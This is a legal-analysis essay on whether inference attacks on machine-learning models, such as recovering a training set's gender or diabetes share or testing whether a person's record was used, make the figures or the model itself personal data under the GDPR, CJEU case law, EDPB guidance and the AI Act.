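Parisot and colleagues inferred the share of men in the training data of models that detect open mouths, and they argue that such a leak can amount to a privacy breach. One of their arguments rests on data minimisation, the GDPR's rule that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs. Detecting an open mouth requires only the mouth, so if the model reveals the proportion of men and women in its training data, they say, its developer used too much of each face.

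An advantage of this argument is that it works whether or not the percentage is personal data, because the rule already applies to the photographs. But a leak is poor evidence that the training set held more data than necessary. Parisot and colleagues concede that cropping the photographs to the mouth might not be enough, because other researchers have found signs of sex in unexpected parts of the face. A model could therefore leak even if it was trained only on the data it needed. Nor would the apparent absence of a leak show that the training data was kept to the minimum.

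Their more ambitious argument borrows from a 2018 paper by Veale, Binns and Edwards, who compared models that are open to attack with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. After *Breyer*, such data can be personal even if someone else holds the key. Parisot and colleagues conclude that inferring new facts about a training set would be a breach too, even if the developer never released any personal data. The comparison works for an attack that recovers Anna's face from a model, and it raises the question of whether the model itself is personal data. It doesn't work for the share of men. With pseudonymised data, a hidden key connects each record to a person, but there is no key to a percentage. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach also has to involve personal data, so the argument assumes what it needs to prove. (They also describe the balance of the sexes as sensitive biometric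 data, although sex is not a special category.)

Their argument is much stronger for a different property, whether the training set contains pictures of Anna. The attacker could train some shadow models on sets that include pictures of her and others on sets that don't, and use them to test whether the target's training set contained her. Ordinary membership inference requires the exact photograph that the developer used, while this version would work with any pictures of her, at least in principle. "The training set contains Anna" satisfies all four elements, but it is no longer a statement about group composition. Parisot and colleagues describe this attack but don't test it.

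### When the figure is about Anna

Suppose a clinic trains a model on its patients' records, and an attacker infers that 95% of those patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the general population. If the attacker knows that Anna's record was in the training set, and knows nothing else about her health, the estimated chance that she has diabetes rises from 10% to 95%.

Usually the attacker will be less certain about Anna. If m is the chance that she is in the set, s the share with diabetes in the set and b the rate among everyone else, then

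P(Anna has diabetes) = m × s + (1 − m) × b

With a 60% chance of membership, this is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61, or 61%. The table shows how quickly the effect shrinks when either number is lower.

| Chance that Anna is in the set | 95% of the set has diabetes | 50% of the set has diabetes | 20% of the set has diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 61% | 34% | 16% |
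| 20% | 27% | 18% | 12% |

Diabetes is more likely than not only if the share is high and the chance of membership is above 47%. Errors in the inference weaken the conclusion further. Suppose the attacker started with two equally likely candidates for the share, 95% and 10%, and used a test that is right nine times in ten. The expected share is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%, and the chance of diabetes falls from 61% to 56%.

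The attack is easier if the clinic drew its training records at random from all its patients, because the share in the set is then about the same as the share among the patients. The attacker needs to know only that Anna is a patient, which a neighbour or an employer might easily know, and not whether her record was used. Leaving her record out of the training set would not protect her, because the other patients' data would still support a conclusion about her, just as data about the haemophiliac support one about his son.

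"Anna probably has diabetes" meets all four elements. She is an identified living person, the statement is about her health, and it need not be true. It also raises the stricter rules on inferences about health. Whether the 95% figure alone is personal data is less clear. Under the Working Party's reasoning about purpose, the figure would relate to Anna if an insurer obtained it to assess her, but not if a researcher who had never heard of her used it to study clinics.

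When a training set is small, its group composition can also reveal facts about individuals. If an attacker infers that exactly one of the three people in a training set has diabetes, and the attacker is that person, they learn that the other two don't. Small sets also make it easier to turn an estimate into a count. With ten people, the share must be a multiple of 10%, so an estimate that is off by less than five percentage points gives the exact number. With the 6,500 conversations in Huang and colleagues' sets, the error would have to be below 0.008 points. Their best average error was 1.1 points, or about 70 conversations. It is doubtful that anyone could get within five points on a model trained on ten people, since the experiments used hundreds or thousands of records.

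The relevant count is the number of people, which can be much lower than the number of records. CelebA has about 20 photographs per celebrity. A thousand photographs at that rate would cover only 50 people, and a thousand from someone's phone might show mostly one family.

If everyone in the set shares an attribute, the size of the set doesn't matter. "All the patients had diabetes" reveals something about each patient, whether there are ten or 50,000, and so does "none of the borrowers was over 60" about each borrower. Attackers in the census experiments also detected these uniform compositions most reliably. But the shared attribute is often obvious without an attack, as it is for the patients in a diabetes study.

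The group composition of a training set is most clearly personal data in federated learning where each participant's data come from one person, a case that Domingo-Ferrer himself allows. Suppose phones jointly train a model on heart measurements, and an attacker who can see the separate updates infers that 30% of the readings on Anna's phone were irregular. Formally, this is still the composition of a training set, but all the records are hers. The Working Party similarly wrote that patterns across many prescriptions can be personal data about the doctor who wrote them, even if the patients are anonymous. Whoever runs the training will often know which account sent each update, and so can easily identify Anna.

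If she shares the phone with her family, the link is weaker, as in the Working Party's example of an office telephone that both an employee and the cleaners might use. If the participant is a hospital with 50,000 patients, the figure is again an ordinary group figure.

### Comparing two versions of a model

If Anna asks the company to delete her data and it trains a new version of the model without her record, an attacker might try to learn about her by inferring the group composition of each version's training set. The difference should reveal which group she belonged to.

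If one record is deleted from a training set of 1,000 in which the group's share is 30%, the new share is 299/999, or 29.93%, if the record belonged to the group, and 300/999, or 30.03%, if it did not. The attacker has to detect this difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The lowest average error in the experiments with language models was 1.1 points, eleven times as large. Some errors would affect both versions of the model equally and cancel out, but two models trained from different random starting values also differ by chance. Membership inference seems better suited to this task.

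Subtraction does work with exact numbers. If the company published that 300 of 1,000 patients had diabetes and, after Anna left, that 299 of 999 did, anyone who knew she had left could work out that she had diabetes. In this case, the exact figures in the documentation would reveal more about her than the model does.

It can also work for a large batch of deletions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients withdraw together and the share with diabetes falls from 30% to 23%. The number of diabetics drops from 300 to 207, so 93 of the 100 who left had diabetes, and anyone known to have left is in much the same position as Anna with a share of 95%. But if each estimate could be off by up to one percentage point, the attacker could conclude only that between 74 and 100 of those who left had diabetes.

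### Will the definition change?

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would have changed the identifiability test. Information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. This rule is close to *EDPS v SRB*. But the proposal went further than the Court, because the information would have stayed non-personal for that organisation even if a later recipient could identify the person. In a 2023 case, the Court held that vehicle identification numbers could be personal data for the manufacturer too when it passed them to someone able to identify the owners.

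According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EU's data protection authorities wanted the definition to state what personal data is, instead of what it is not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, since that would let it redraw the boundaries of the law. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, warned that large amounts of advertising data would formally become non-personal and that hostile states could exploit them. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven member states, supported the Commission. When the governments prepared to drop the new definition in February, the federations protested that this would undermine one of the main simplifications in the package.

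The governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped it anyway and drafted a new Article 29a in its place. The article would move part of recital 26, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used, into the binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the June draft gave the EDPB 12 months to give that opinion. The same draft mentioned an organisation's "actual" capabilities to identify people, but only in a recital.

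Ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October 2026 without adopting it, and agreed on the Council's position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. White writes that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, while *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a "relative" one. Both accounts can be right, because the words of Article 4(1) would stay as they are and the Court already reads them in a relative way.

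Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy.

None of the competing texts would make "20% of the training faces were women's" personal data, because they differ over who must be able to identify a person, and this figure doesn't relate to a particular person. The choice between them would matter more for small training sets. Suppose a researcher infers that all twelve patients in a village clinic's training set had the same illness, and publishes this without knowing who they are, though their neighbours may know. The Working Party described a comparable case, in which a journal published an X-ray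 with the patient's unusual first name, and people who knew of her illness could recognise her. Under the Commission's proposal, the researcher could have argued that the figure was not personal data in the researcher's own hands, even if the neighbours could identify the patients. That argument is much weaker under the current definition.

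## How does data protection law treat attributes inferred about a person?

A guess that Anna probably has diabetes is personal data about her, even if she does not have it. It is less clear when such a guess also gets the stricter protection for special category data, and what Anna can do about the guess.

A false statement about a person can still be personal data under the GDPR, because Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The regulation also covers predictions in its definition of profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by analysing or predicting their health, work performance or movements.

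Article 9 is less clear. It covers data "revealing" some traits, such as political opinions, and data "concerning" others, such as health or sexual orientation. Someone may be able to deduce such traits from a name, a purchase or a photograph that doesn't state them. Since 2022 the CJEU has ruled several times on when the possibility of such a deduction is enough to bring data under Article 9.

### A partner's name, a web page and a box of tablets

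The first of these rulings was the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call OT. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including details of the person's spouse or partner. One head who had not filed a declaration challenged the commission's decision against him. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it usually shows whether someone has a partner of the same sex.

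The CJEU held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data under Article 9. That article refers to data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had observed that "revealing" fits an indirect deduction, while "concerning" suggests a closer link. On that reading, Article 9 would cover clues to someone's politics but not clues to their sexual orientation. The Court rejected the distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". The judgment sets no minimum probability for the inference, and the Court did not have to consider a weak clue, because a partner's name is strong evidence.

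The clues were weaker in *Meta Platforms* (2023). Facebook's owner collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the visits to their accounts. Someone who opens a political party's website may be a member, a journalist or an opponent. Germany's competition authority objected to the practice, and the dispute reached the CJEU. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the processing can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it. A visit alone can sometimes be enough, but the Court left the German court to check what the data revealed.

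The ruling also makes it hard to keep a large dataset outside Article 9. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's prohibition.

The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) deals most directly with probability. A German pharmacy owner sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon, some of them without prescription. A competitor sued because customers had not given explicit consent to the use of their health data. Customers had entered a name, a delivery address and the details of the medicine they wanted. But someone who orders tablets may be buying them for a parent or to keep at home, and the Advocate General had found the link to the customer's own health too speculative.

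The CJEU disagreed with him. It held that the order details are health data even if the medicines are meant for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability and not with absolute certainty" (quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*). It did not give a figure for that probability. The Court added that the information might equally concern another person for whom the customer was ordering.

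### Is any clue enough?

Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* draws the sweeping conclusion from such rulings that the "mere possibility" of deducing a protected characteristic triggers Article 9. Two later judgments point in different directions on this question.

In the first case, described in Woods's *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025), an unknown user of an online marketplace run by Russmedia posted an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed the advert within an hour, but copies remained on other websites. The Court held that a claim about someone's sex life is special category data whether or not it is true. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) notes that this extends to adverts that reveal such things only indirectly.

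According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Russmedia Digital and Inform Media Press* (2025), the marketplace operator must identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must then verify that the advertiser is the person in the advert or has that person's explicit consent.

In *Case C-474/24* (July 2026), the CJEU limited when data count as health data because of what can be inferred from them. Austria's anti-doping agency publishes the names of banned athletes with their sport, their violation and the length of the ban. A related disciplinary body also names the banned substance in its press releases. Four athletes argued that these were health data. The CJEU held that a doping ban alone reveals nothing about an athlete's health, and that even the name of the substance is "generally insufficient". These details do become health data if other information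 connects them to the athlete's health, for instance when an athlete took the substance because of a particular illness but never applied for a medical exemption.

The Court treats an order for tablets as revealing something about health, but generally not a drug in an athlete's body. One way to reconcile the rulings is to ask how much the information changes the odds that someone is ill. People mostly buy heartburn tablets because somebody has heartburn, but athletes often take banned substances to win. The Court did not explain the difference this way. Still, the doping judgment is hard to fit with the "mere possibility" reading, since there is always some possibility that an athlete took a banned substance for an illness.

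This limit applies to raw information from which somebody might deduce an illness. It is much less help to someone who has already made that deduction and recorded it. If an insurer records "Anna, 61% chance of diabetes", the entry is explicitly about her health. The same is probably true of "12%", even if the average is 10%, although none of these cases tested such a weak prediction.

### A right to reasonable inferences

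Classifying an inference as personal data does not give the person it describes much power over it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR's rights work well for data people provide, such as an address, but poorly for conclusions companies draw from that data.

Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded, partly from CJEU rulings, that data protection law as the Court interprets it gives people little means of contesting whether an assessment is sound. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis in their files, and the Court held that the analysis was not in itself personal data. In *Nowak*, the Court did treat an examiner's comments as personal data about the candidate, but added that a candidate could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam. Predictions are even harder to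 contest. If a lender records that Anna will probably default in five years, she cannot prove today that the prediction is false.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions. For example, an insurer that wanted to infer diabetes from people's shopping and set premiums accordingly would first have to show that shopping data is an acceptable basis for inferring diabetes, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for setting premiums, and that the data and method are statistically reliable. A customer could then challenge the result.

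Existing law arguably offers more protection against inferences than it seemed to in 2019. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates someone's credit score, if a lender draws strongly on that score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an explanation of how their data was used. For sensitive traits, Article 9 is stricter than the proposed right to reasonable inferences, because it prohibits even reasonable inferences unless an exception applies. But a company that guesses someone's income to choose which adverts to show them makes no sensitive inference, and probably no decision serious enough for the rulings to apply.

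An inference can also do harm because it is right. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) recounts how the American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases of unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. Better statistics would not have helped those customers. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two conditions could have, since they concern whether anyone should draw the inference at all. However, a company and its customers may disagree about what is acceptable.

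Solove doubts that the usual legal tools, consent and separate rules for sensitive data, can deal with inferences. He argues that people cannot meaningfully consent to conclusions nobody told them about, and that a law cannot easily treat sensitive data separately when ordinary data reveals so much. He cites research that used Facebook likes to infer drug use with 65% accuracy, party affiliation with 85% and race with 95%. *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) describes ordinary signals in automated ad auctions as another source of such inferences.

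Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing ordinary personal data, so Solove overstates when he describes the regulation as requiring opt-in consent. His objection is still strongest where the EU relies on explicit consent, as the Court did for the pharmacy's customers.

### Labelling a face

Vision systems make these inferences openly. Suppose a shop's camera labels everyone who walks past, including Anna, by age, gender and ethnicity. A clear picture of her face is personal data if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify her from it. Deleting the picture a second later doesn't undo the processing. The table shows how the GDPR would then classify what the system does.

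| What the system does | Status under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Labels Anna "about 40" | Ordinary personal data |
| Labels her "woman" | Ordinary personal data |
| Labels her "East Asian" | Special category data, because it reveals racial or ethnic origin |
| Notes that she wears a headscarf | Ordinary in itself, but special category data if it reveals her religion |
| Measures her face to recognise her next time | Special category data, as biometric data used to identify someone uniquely |

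The European Data Protection Board made a similar distinction in its guidelines on video devices (2020). In one example, a shop chooses adverts according to the age and gender of the customer in front of the screen. If the system only sorts people into types and creates no template for recognising an individual, the Board does not treat this as biometric processing under Article 9. A company could therefore avoid Article 9's rule on biometric data by not recognising anyone, but if it added an ethnicity label, Article 9 would still apply because it also covers data revealing ethnic origin.

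The label does not have to be reliable to count as special category data. Suppose 5% of passers-by belong to some ethnic group, and the system classifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else correctly. Among 1,000 people, it correctly labels 45 of the 50 members and wrongly labels 95 of the other 950 as members. About two-thirds of the 140 people with the label do not belong to the group. On the reasoning in *Meta Platforms* and *Russmedia*, all 140 labels are special category data.

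The Court has not settled whether an unlabelled photograph of a face is special category data. A face often gives some indication of ethnic origin, and the Court said in *Meta Platforms* that the controller's aim is irrelevant. Taken literally, that would make almost every portrait special category data, including the celebrity faces in CelebA. Under the Board's less strict guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but Article 9 applies if somebody analyses footage to deduce a sensitive trait. That approach depends on the aim, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's later wording, though the doping judgment gives some support to a narrower reading.

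### Is gender sensitive data?

Under the GDPR, even the gender label on a single face is not sensitive biometric data, so Parisot and colleagues are wrong to apply that term to the balance of men and women in a training set. Gender is not on the Article 9 list. Biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and the label "woman" does not, because it fits half the population.

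Their paper also mentions that an attacker might infer whether more than 20% of the faces belong to non-white people. This property does concern a listed characteristic, but it too describes a set of photographs rather than a person.

Gender can contribute to a sensitive inference. In the Lithuanian case, two partners' genders together indicated a sexual orientation. A gender label that contradicts someone's official documents might suggest that they are transgender, and Article 9 could apply if this revealed something about their health.

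The law also protects ordinary personal data. In *Mousse* (2025), the CJEU held that a railway did not need to know whether a customer was "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell a ticket. In *Deldits* (2025), a case brought by a refugee in Hungary, it held that an authority must correct a person's gender in a public register if the entry is inaccurate. Anna could use the same right to correction if the shop recorded her as a man.

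### The ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act (2024), which is separate from the GDPR, bans some biometric categorisation systems, including some that label faces. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU to sort individual people by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

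The ban is narrower than Article 9 of the GDPR in some respects. It does not mention health. It also uses the term "race" where the GDPR uses "racial or ethnic origin", so a company might argue that a label such as "Kurdish" falls outside it. The ban does not cover age or gender, so it does not stop a shop from choosing adverts by gender.

The ban is broader in another respect, because the AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require the data to identify anyone uniquely. A camera system that infers the race of passers-by can break the ban without recognising any of them. The ban also applies when people consent, whereas explicit consent is one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

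The AI Act exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so the Act does not stop a developer from tagging training photographs by race to check whether some group is missing. It also exempts some sorting of biometric data by the police. Its definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are a minor and technically necessary part of another service, such as a shopping site's filter that shows how glasses would look on the customer's face.

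### The UK, Brazil and California

British law has almost the same wording as the GDPR, but Woods points out that CJEU decisions made after 2020 do not bind British courts, although the courts may take them into account. All the rulings on indirect revelation, from the Lithuanian declarations to the doping bans, came after that date. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office is more cautious. Under it, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. An educated guess does not count unless the organisation means to treat someone differently because of it. A British website that merely stored a customer's surname would therefore face little legal risk, even if the name hinted at an ethnic origin.

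Brazil's LGPD extends its rules on sensitive data to any processing of personal data that reveals sensitive data and could harm the person. The EU rule has no harm condition. But the LGPD treats biometric data linked to a person as sensitive even if nobody uses it for unique identification, so a company that measures faces only to guess ages may be subject to stricter rules in Brazil than in the EU.

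California's law is the most explicit about inferences. The *California Consumer Privacy Act*'s examples of personal information include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers may ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them itself. But the business's purpose matters more in California than in the EU. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information only if the business has the purpose of inferring characteristics about them.

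The Californian statute also expressly excludes aggregate information about a group of consumers from its definition of personal information, if nobody can reasonably link that information to a particular consumer or household.

### One classifier, two inferences

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a program that labels faces by ethnicity. A shop uses the program with its camera, and the program labels Anna "East Asian". An outsider queries the same program and infers that 12% of the faces in its training set were East Asian. Both findings concern ethnicity and come from the same parameters.

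Because the shop's label is about Anna, she can ask for a copy of it, have it corrected, and complain to a regulator. The shop needs an exception under Article 9 and must also avoid the AI Act's ban. None of the 50,000 people in the training set can make similar demands about the 12% figure, because it is not about any of them individually. Even if the true share were 20%, nobody could use the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

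How strictly the law treats an inference therefore depends little on its accuracy. The GDPR applies some of its strictest rules to a wrong guess about one passer-by, but it normally doesn't cover a figure for the training set, however accurate.

Article 9 adds protection to data that is already personal, so it cannot turn a percentage about a group into personal data. The CJEU has applied Article 9 broadly, to data that reveals sensitive attributes only indirectly, but in each case where it did so, the Court began with information about an identifiable person and asked whether that information was sensitive.

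The AI Act's ban does not cover the outsider's inference either, since it applies to systems that categorise people individually. But the outsider now has to sort the photographs for the shadow models by ethnicity instead of sex. If the people in the photographs are identifiable, those labels are special category data, so a researcher in the EU would need both a legal basis and an exception, such as the one for scientific research.

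## Can leakage make the model itself personal data?

A model that reveals only a group's share of its training data, however accurately, is probably not personal data, but one that lets someone recover facts about particular people in that data probably is. This matters most to companies that buy, sell or download models. If the smile detector's parameter file is personal data, then storing it, sending it to a customer and running it are all processing under the GDPR, and each needs a legal basis. If the file is anonymous, the GDPR still covers the training photographs and the faces that users show to the detector, but not the detector itself.

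### The model as a coded copy

The argument that some models are personal data goes back to *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018). Companies had begun to trade models instead of data, partly because data protection law restricts trade in data. Meanwhile, security researchers were learning to recover information about training records from models. Veale and colleagues make separate legal arguments for two kinds of attack, model inversion and membership inference.

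Under one definition of model inversion, the attacker already knows something about people in the training set and uses the model to learn more about them. For example, researchers inferred patients' genetic markers from some demographic details and a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner. This kind of attack is also called attribute inference, or reconstruction when the attacker recovers a whole face.

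Veale and colleagues compare a model that is vulnerable to such an attack with pseudonymised data. The model corresponds to the coded records, and the attacker's own data to the key. Under *Breyer*, coded records can be personal data even if someone else holds the key. Since *EDPS v SRB*, whether the model is personal data may also depend on who holds the model.

The comparison doesn't work for membership inference, which recovers no records. The argument there relies instead on *Nowak*, in which the Court read "any information" to include more than sensitive or private facts. On that reading, "Anna's photograph was in the training set" is personal data about her, even if the fact is trivial.

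Neither argument extends to property inference, which Veale and colleagues mention only in passing, as a way to uncover trade secrets. A group's percentage of the training set contains no record about Anna and does not show whether she is in the set.

They also doubted their own proposal, calling it "far from advisable as a foundation for future algorithmic governance". The proposal would make people's rights over a model depend on a security flaw, even though a model can harm people without leaking anything. Proving the flaw could also require a matching dataset that neither the person affected nor the regulator has.

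### Two conditions for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data can itself be personal data. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it sometimes can, and that authorities must assess each model separately. A generator trained to imitate one person's voice is clearly not anonymous, because its purpose is to give out information about that person.

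The smile detector has no such purpose, but information about individuals may still remain in its parameters. For a model like this to be anonymous, the likelihood of two things must be insignificant:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Both conditions use recital 26's test of reasonably likely means. For a model, the relevant factors include the training data, the training method and how the developer releases the model. A model that anyone can download has to withstand more attacks than a model that only employees can use. The assessment should also consider direct access to the model, even if the public can only query it.

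The developer has to supply the evidence. The Opinion's examples of attacks to test against are attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits property inference. The closest reference in the discussion of anonymity is a footnote citing a paper on correlation inference, which recovers how strongly two columns of the training data are related.

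The list includes "attribute inference", which some papers use as a name for the group-level attack, but it does not cover property inference. The EDPB's conditions concern "personal data regarding individuals", so testing the smile detector for attribute inference in this sense means checking whether an attacker can learn that Anna wore a headscarf, not how many of the women did.

The conditions must also hold "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. Suppose a membership test recognises 50 unusual photographs out of 50,000 in the training set with near certainty, never wrongly flags a photograph from outside the set, and does no better than guessing on the rest. On equal numbers of training photographs and new ones, its accuracy would be about 50.05%, hardly better than guessing. The model would still expose 50 people, and a developer who reported only the average would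 miss them.

### What counts as an inference?

The Opinion refers authorities to earlier guidance, the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). It describes three risks that a well-anonymised dataset should exclude:

- Singling out: someone can isolate the records that identify a person.
- Linkability: someone can connect two records about the same person or group.
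- Inference: someone can deduce the value of an attribute from other attributes "with significant probability".

If a dataset rules out singling out, linking and inference, it may count as anonymous. Otherwise, the organisation has to examine the risk of identification more thoroughly. The Article 29 Working Party designed these three tests with tables in mind. A model usually has no rows to single out or link, so inference is the most important test for it.

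The inference test, read literally, might cover a group's share of the training data. In its summary, the Working Party asks whether someone can infer information "concerning an individual", but elsewhere it mentions inferences about "individuals or groups".

Its examples support the narrower reading. The Working Party accepts as anonymous the statement that a route has 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays, provided the company deletes the data on individual journeys. In another example, a table of patients shows that 10 of the 11 men born in 1964 had a heart attack. Anyone who knows that Mr Smith is one of these men can infer that he very probably had one. The 91% share makes this inference possible, but the Working Party objects to what the inference reveals about Mr Smith.

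A computer scientist might say that the share has leaked in both examples, but a lawyer would ask whether anyone could use it to learn something about a particular person.

Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016), in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, criticised the 2014 test because only useless datasets would pass a broad reading of it. People analyse data to infer things, such as how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. Acs and colleagues proposed predicting a fact about someone twice, once from anonymised data based on everyone's records and once from a version made without that person's record. If the two predictions are about the same, the inference comes from the group and is acceptable, as long as the group is large. If they differ, the inference depends on the person's own record. The researchers accept that some group inferences can still do harm, so they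 also want an ethics committee to review each release.

The EDPB has proposed a similar comparison in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion.

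Under the draft, data passes the inference test if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. A specific inference is about one identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under assessment, and not be available from general knowledge or population-wide data.

"A fifth of the faces were women's" is not specific, so it passes. The draft also explains why a general fact does not become personal data just because someone applies it to a person. Someone who reads "Green is a popular colour" might infer that Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement about the colour is not. Similarly, a bank can use patterns in old loan records to assess a new applicant without turning those records into data about the applicant. If a program labels a passer-by "East Asian",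 the label is therefore personal data about her, but applying it does not make the program personal data about her.

### Ninety-five per cent of the patients

The draft is harder to apply when almost everyone in a training set shares an attribute. If the clinic's model reveals that 95% of the patients in its training set had diabetes, an attacker who knows that Anna was one of those patients can conclude that she probably had it too. Removing her record would hardly change the percentage, so by the draft's comparison, this conclusion appears to come from the other patients' data rather than hers.

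One example in the EDPB's draft suggests the opposite. A line manager learns that everyone in the team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5. The draft says this result relates to each team member, although removing any one answer would leave it unchanged.

Tracing how someone reached the conclusion, the method the draft prefers, might resolve the conflict. The manager knows that each employee took part, and the attacker knows that Anna is in the set. Both apply the figure to the people it describes, whereas the bank applies old patterns to somebody new. On this view, the 95% figure can count against the clinic's model. But the comparison with and without a person's record is much easier to automate, and a developer who relied on it alone would probably conclude that the model was safe.

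### Hamburg's objection

Five months before the EDPB's Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the opposite position. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models do not store personal data. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. Unlike an IP address or an exam script, the authority says, these fragments and probabilities have no targeted link to a person.

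The authority accepts that attackers have extracted training text from some models. But it thinks such attacks may take disproportionate effort or be illegal, so they may not be means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. It is not persuaded by a report that one attack cost only $200, because that figure covers only the queries, not the expertise or the work of checking the output against nine terabytes of text. In 2023, Denmark's authority had already compared a model to a statistical report.

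The comparison suits a model that reveals only a group's share of the training data. It is less convincing for a model that can output someone's address, since splitting a name into four pieces does not make it anonymous if the model reliably puts them back together. The EDPB says information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Its 2026 draft also casts doubt on the argument about effort. There, the EDPB says most known re-identification techniques need limited resources, although some that work on aggregate data need more computing power, and it expects AI agents to reduce the resources needed further.

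In a footnote to its paper, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) says that attacks revealing statistical properties of the training data, or whether a record was in it, show what a developer probably used for training, not what the model stores. This leads to the same result as the EDPB's approach for statistical properties but not for membership, because Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as information that relates to a person, and "Anna's record was used" relates to Anna even if the model contains no copy of her record. The footnote also uses "model inversion" for attacks on statistical properties, while Veale and colleagues use it for recovering facts about individuals. A developer who reports that a model "resists model inversion" should therefore say which meaning they intend.

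Other authorities have not followed Hamburg. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), wrote that models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data, and opened a consultation on how to address this. The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position, treating the prompt as the means of identification. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter that prompt depends on the application.

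The French authority, the CNIL, applied the EDPB's approach in guidance published in July 2025. It expects developers who train on personal data to analyse whether the model has memorised any, often by attacking it themselves, and to document the result. It also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. If filters and limits on access make extraction unlikely enough, using the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model alone would not.

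### Two smile detectors

Suppose a company has two smile detectors, A and B. It trained detector A on 50,000 photographs, a fifth of which show women. An attacker can estimate the share of women to within two percentage points, but attempts at membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction do no better than guessing. The company trained detector B on only 500 photographs, for so long that it memorised details of individual photographs. An attacker cannot estimate the share of women, but anyone who has a photograph can tell almost with certainty whether the company used it in training.

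Both are technically plausible, because the mix of men and women in the training data affects how a model processes faces in general, while memorisation affects how it responds to particular photographs.

Under the EDPB's Opinion, detector A should count as anonymous and detector B should not. A's leak contains nothing about any one of the 50,000 people, though it might interest a competitor or a journalist far more than B's. B leaks facts about individuals, and someone is reasonably likely to be able to obtain them if the detector is on sale and Anna's picture is online.

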